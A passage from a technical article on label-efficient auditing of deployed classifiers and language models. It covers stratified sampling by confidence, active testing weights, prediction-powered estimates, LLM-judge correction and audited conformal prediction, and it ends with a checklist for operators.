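Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, analyze this estimator for language models. It doesn't require calibration, because confidence only determines which group a case belongs to. Even if the model is badly overconfident, the estimate is right on average. (The variance above leaves out a small correction for sampling without replacement.)

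Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 predictions are confident and 1,000 are contested, and 30% of the contested ones are wrong. The operator can label 200 predictions. The table gives the standard error of the estimated overall error rate, in percentage points, for several ways of dividing the labels between the two groups. The confident predictions are still sound in one column, where only 2% are wrong, but 20% of them are wrong in the other.

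| Labels for confident cases | Labels for contested cases | 2% of confident cases wrong | 20% of confident cases wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 147 | 53 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 180 | 20 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Using most of the labels on contested cases gives the worst estimate in both situations. Using all of them there would be even worse, because the operator would know that contested cases add about 3 points to the overall error rate but nothing about the other 90% of the batch. The total could then be anywhere from 3% to 93%. Labeling 147 confident and 53 contested cases is best if the confident predictions are sound, but the operator can't know that in advance. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size, 180 and 20, gives an only slightly worse estimate if the confident predictions are sound and a slightly better one if they aren't.

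Choi and colleagues found that how the labels are divided matters more when there are many groups of very different sizes. They had GPT-5.5 answer 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which it got 80.5% right, and grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 4.6 points when they gave every group the same number of labels, 2.5 points when they divided the labels in proportion to group size, and 2.4 points with the best possible division. By the usual formula, a plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence saved only about a fifth of the labels.

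*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026), a study from Amazon, also uses proportional division by default. Within each group, its method picks cases that look risky more often and gives them less weight in the estimate. On credit-default data with 500 labels, plain random sampling would have needed about 1.4 times as many labels for the same precision. On handwritten digits, where the model was wrong only 1% of the time, it would have needed about nine times as many. The gain depends on how well the risk score picks out the errors, and with a poor score, favoring risky cases can be less precise than choosing at random. Since a shift in the data can ruin a score that used to work, an operator shouldn't count on savings measured on familiar data.

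### Active testing

*Active testing* applies this weighting to individual cases. The operator picks each case with a probability that depends on how likely its prediction is to be wrong, then corrects for the uneven selection. In the batch of 10,000, suppose each contested case is ten times as likely to be picked as each confident one. Out of 190 labels, about 100 go to contested cases and 90 to confident ones. If 30% of the contested and 2% of the confident predictions are wrong, the operator finds about 32 errors. Without the correction, the estimated error rate would be 32 out of 190, or 17%, but the true rate is 4.8%.

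The correction gives each contested case a weight of 0.19 and each confident one a weight of 1.9, in inverse proportion to their chances of selection. The estimate is then

$$\frac{100 \times 0.30 \times 0.19 + 90 \times 0.02 \times 1.9}{190} = 4.8\% .$$

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a version of these weights for picking cases one at a time without replacement. Suppose the operator labels $M$ of $N$ cases and picks the $m$-th, from those still unlabelled, with probability $q_m$. If every remaining case had the same chance, that probability would be $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. The weight of the $m$-th case is

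$$v_m = \frac{u_m - q_m}{q_m}\cdot\frac{N-M}{N-m} + 1 .$$

If every case is equally likely to be chosen, $q_m = u_m$ and the weight is 1. The weighted average is unbiased however the operator sets the probabilities, as long as every case has some chance of being chosen. A plain random sample is also unbiased, as *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes, so active testing can improve on it only by making the estimate more precise.

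Badly chosen probabilities can make the estimate much less precise. If a contested case were a thousand times as likely to be picked as a confident one, only about two of the 190 labels would go to confident cases. A single error among them would raise the estimate by 53 percentage points. Kossen and colleagues prevent this by giving every case a minimum probability.

They also warn against using the model's own entropy to choose which cases to label. For a network trained on 250 images of clothing, choosing cases by entropy gave a less precise estimate than choosing them at random. On a harder image task, the network's own probabilities understated the loss on some confident errors by orders of magnitude. An ensemble trained on the same data caught most of these errors, so it was a better guide. With ensembles, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler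 image data and about half as many on CIFAR-100. These tests used images like those used in training, and after a shift the members of an ensemble may all make the same mistake.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, reduce the number of labels further with predictions from a separate, powerful model. The operator uses these to predict the loss on every case and then corrects the average using the labelled ones:

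$$\hat e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,(e_m - g_m),$$

where $g$ is the predicted loss and $e$ the true one. For example, if the separate model predicts an error rate of 8%, and the labelled cases show that it overstates the rate by 3 points, the estimate is 5%. A poor separate model makes the correction noisier but doesn't bias the estimate. In tests on tabular data and images, the method estimated the loss more accurately than existing ones, and its confidence intervals were narrower.

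Using a language model as the labeller is less promising. Suppose a judge accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones. If it accepts a share $r$ of all answers, the accuracy is

$$\frac{r-\alpha}{s-\alpha} .$$

On a benchmark of questions with images, Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If it accepts 70% of all answers, the estimated accuracy is about 67%, and an error of one point in $r$ shifts this estimate by 2.3 points. Measuring $s$ and $\alpha$ also takes human labels. Choi and colleagues calculated that only six of 56 pairings of a judge with another model would have needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit on a text benchmark, and none would have on the benchmark with images.

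### Audited conformal prediction

Labels from a random audit can also help show where the errors are. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use them to train an "audit model" that predicts whether the deployed model is right. Its inputs include the original features, the deployed model's confidence and entropy, and distances from the training data. Amoukou and colleagues' second model learns from errors on source data, but the audit model is trained on target labels, so it can learn about confident errors that appeared only after the shift.

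Zhou and colleagues combine the audit model with *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The operator uses labelled cases to set how large the sets must be to contain the true answer at least, say, 90% of the time. This guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so the sets can contain the true answer almost always on easy cases and much less often on hard ones.

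In their main artificial test, the labels became random in one part of the input space while the distribution of inputs stayed the same, so no label-free monitor could have detected the problem. The researchers used half of the new labels to train the audit model and the other half to set the size of the answer sets. They compared this with ordinary conformal prediction and with retraining the deployed model on the new labels. The table shows how often the sets contained the true answer on hard cases, those where the deployed model had at most a 50% chance of being right. The audited column is for the most cautious of three versions.

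| New labels | Ordinary | Audited | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45% | 74% | 81% |
| 500 | 45% | 85% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 90% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 45% | 91% | 73% |

The sets from all three methods contained the true answer in about 90% of all cases, so the difference wasn't visible in the overall figure. With 200 labels, the retrained model did best on hard cases, but only because its sets averaged 3.8 of the five possible answers on easy and hard cases alike. The audited sets averaged 2.2 answers. Zhou and colleagues report similar advantages for auditing on tumor images, 10% of which came from an unfamiliar hospital.

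The method depends on a good audit model, which is hard to train on very few labels, especially since half of them must be used to determine the size of the sets. The guarantee also requires that future cases resemble the labelled ones, so the operator needs a new audit after another shift.

### A checklist

An operator can carry out the checks in this order:

1. **Find out which labels are available.** Note how long each kind takes, what it costs and which cases never receive one. If true outcomes take months, check whether an expert can supply a reliable label sooner.
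2. **Replay the past.** Run the frozen model on old labelled batches in time order and compare each label-free estimate with the true error rate. Reject any estimate that missed a past failure.
3. **Look for changed labels.** Compare outcomes for similar cases in different periods. If they differ by more than chance would explain, assume neither covariate shift nor smoothness.
4. **Measure the size of each step.** Compute the transport cost between consecutive batches and compare it with the cost between two samples from the same batch. If a step is unusually large, don't carry old labels across it.
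5. **Audit at random on a fixed schedule.** Divide the labels between confident and contested cases in proportion to their numbers. Do this even when the entropy chart is flat.
6. **Compare the audit with the monitor.** Calculate the audited error rate with a 95% interval. If the label-free estimate falls outside it, report the audited rate and stop using the estimate until someone has found the cause. Compare the confident group separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.
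7. **Audit again after any alarm or known change.** Start with 15 to 30 confident predictions, which is enough to reveal a large failure, and label more if any are wrong.
8. **Spend what remains on contested cases.** Use active testing only with a minimum probability for every case, and record the probability of each selection. Without that record, nobody can correct the estimate later.
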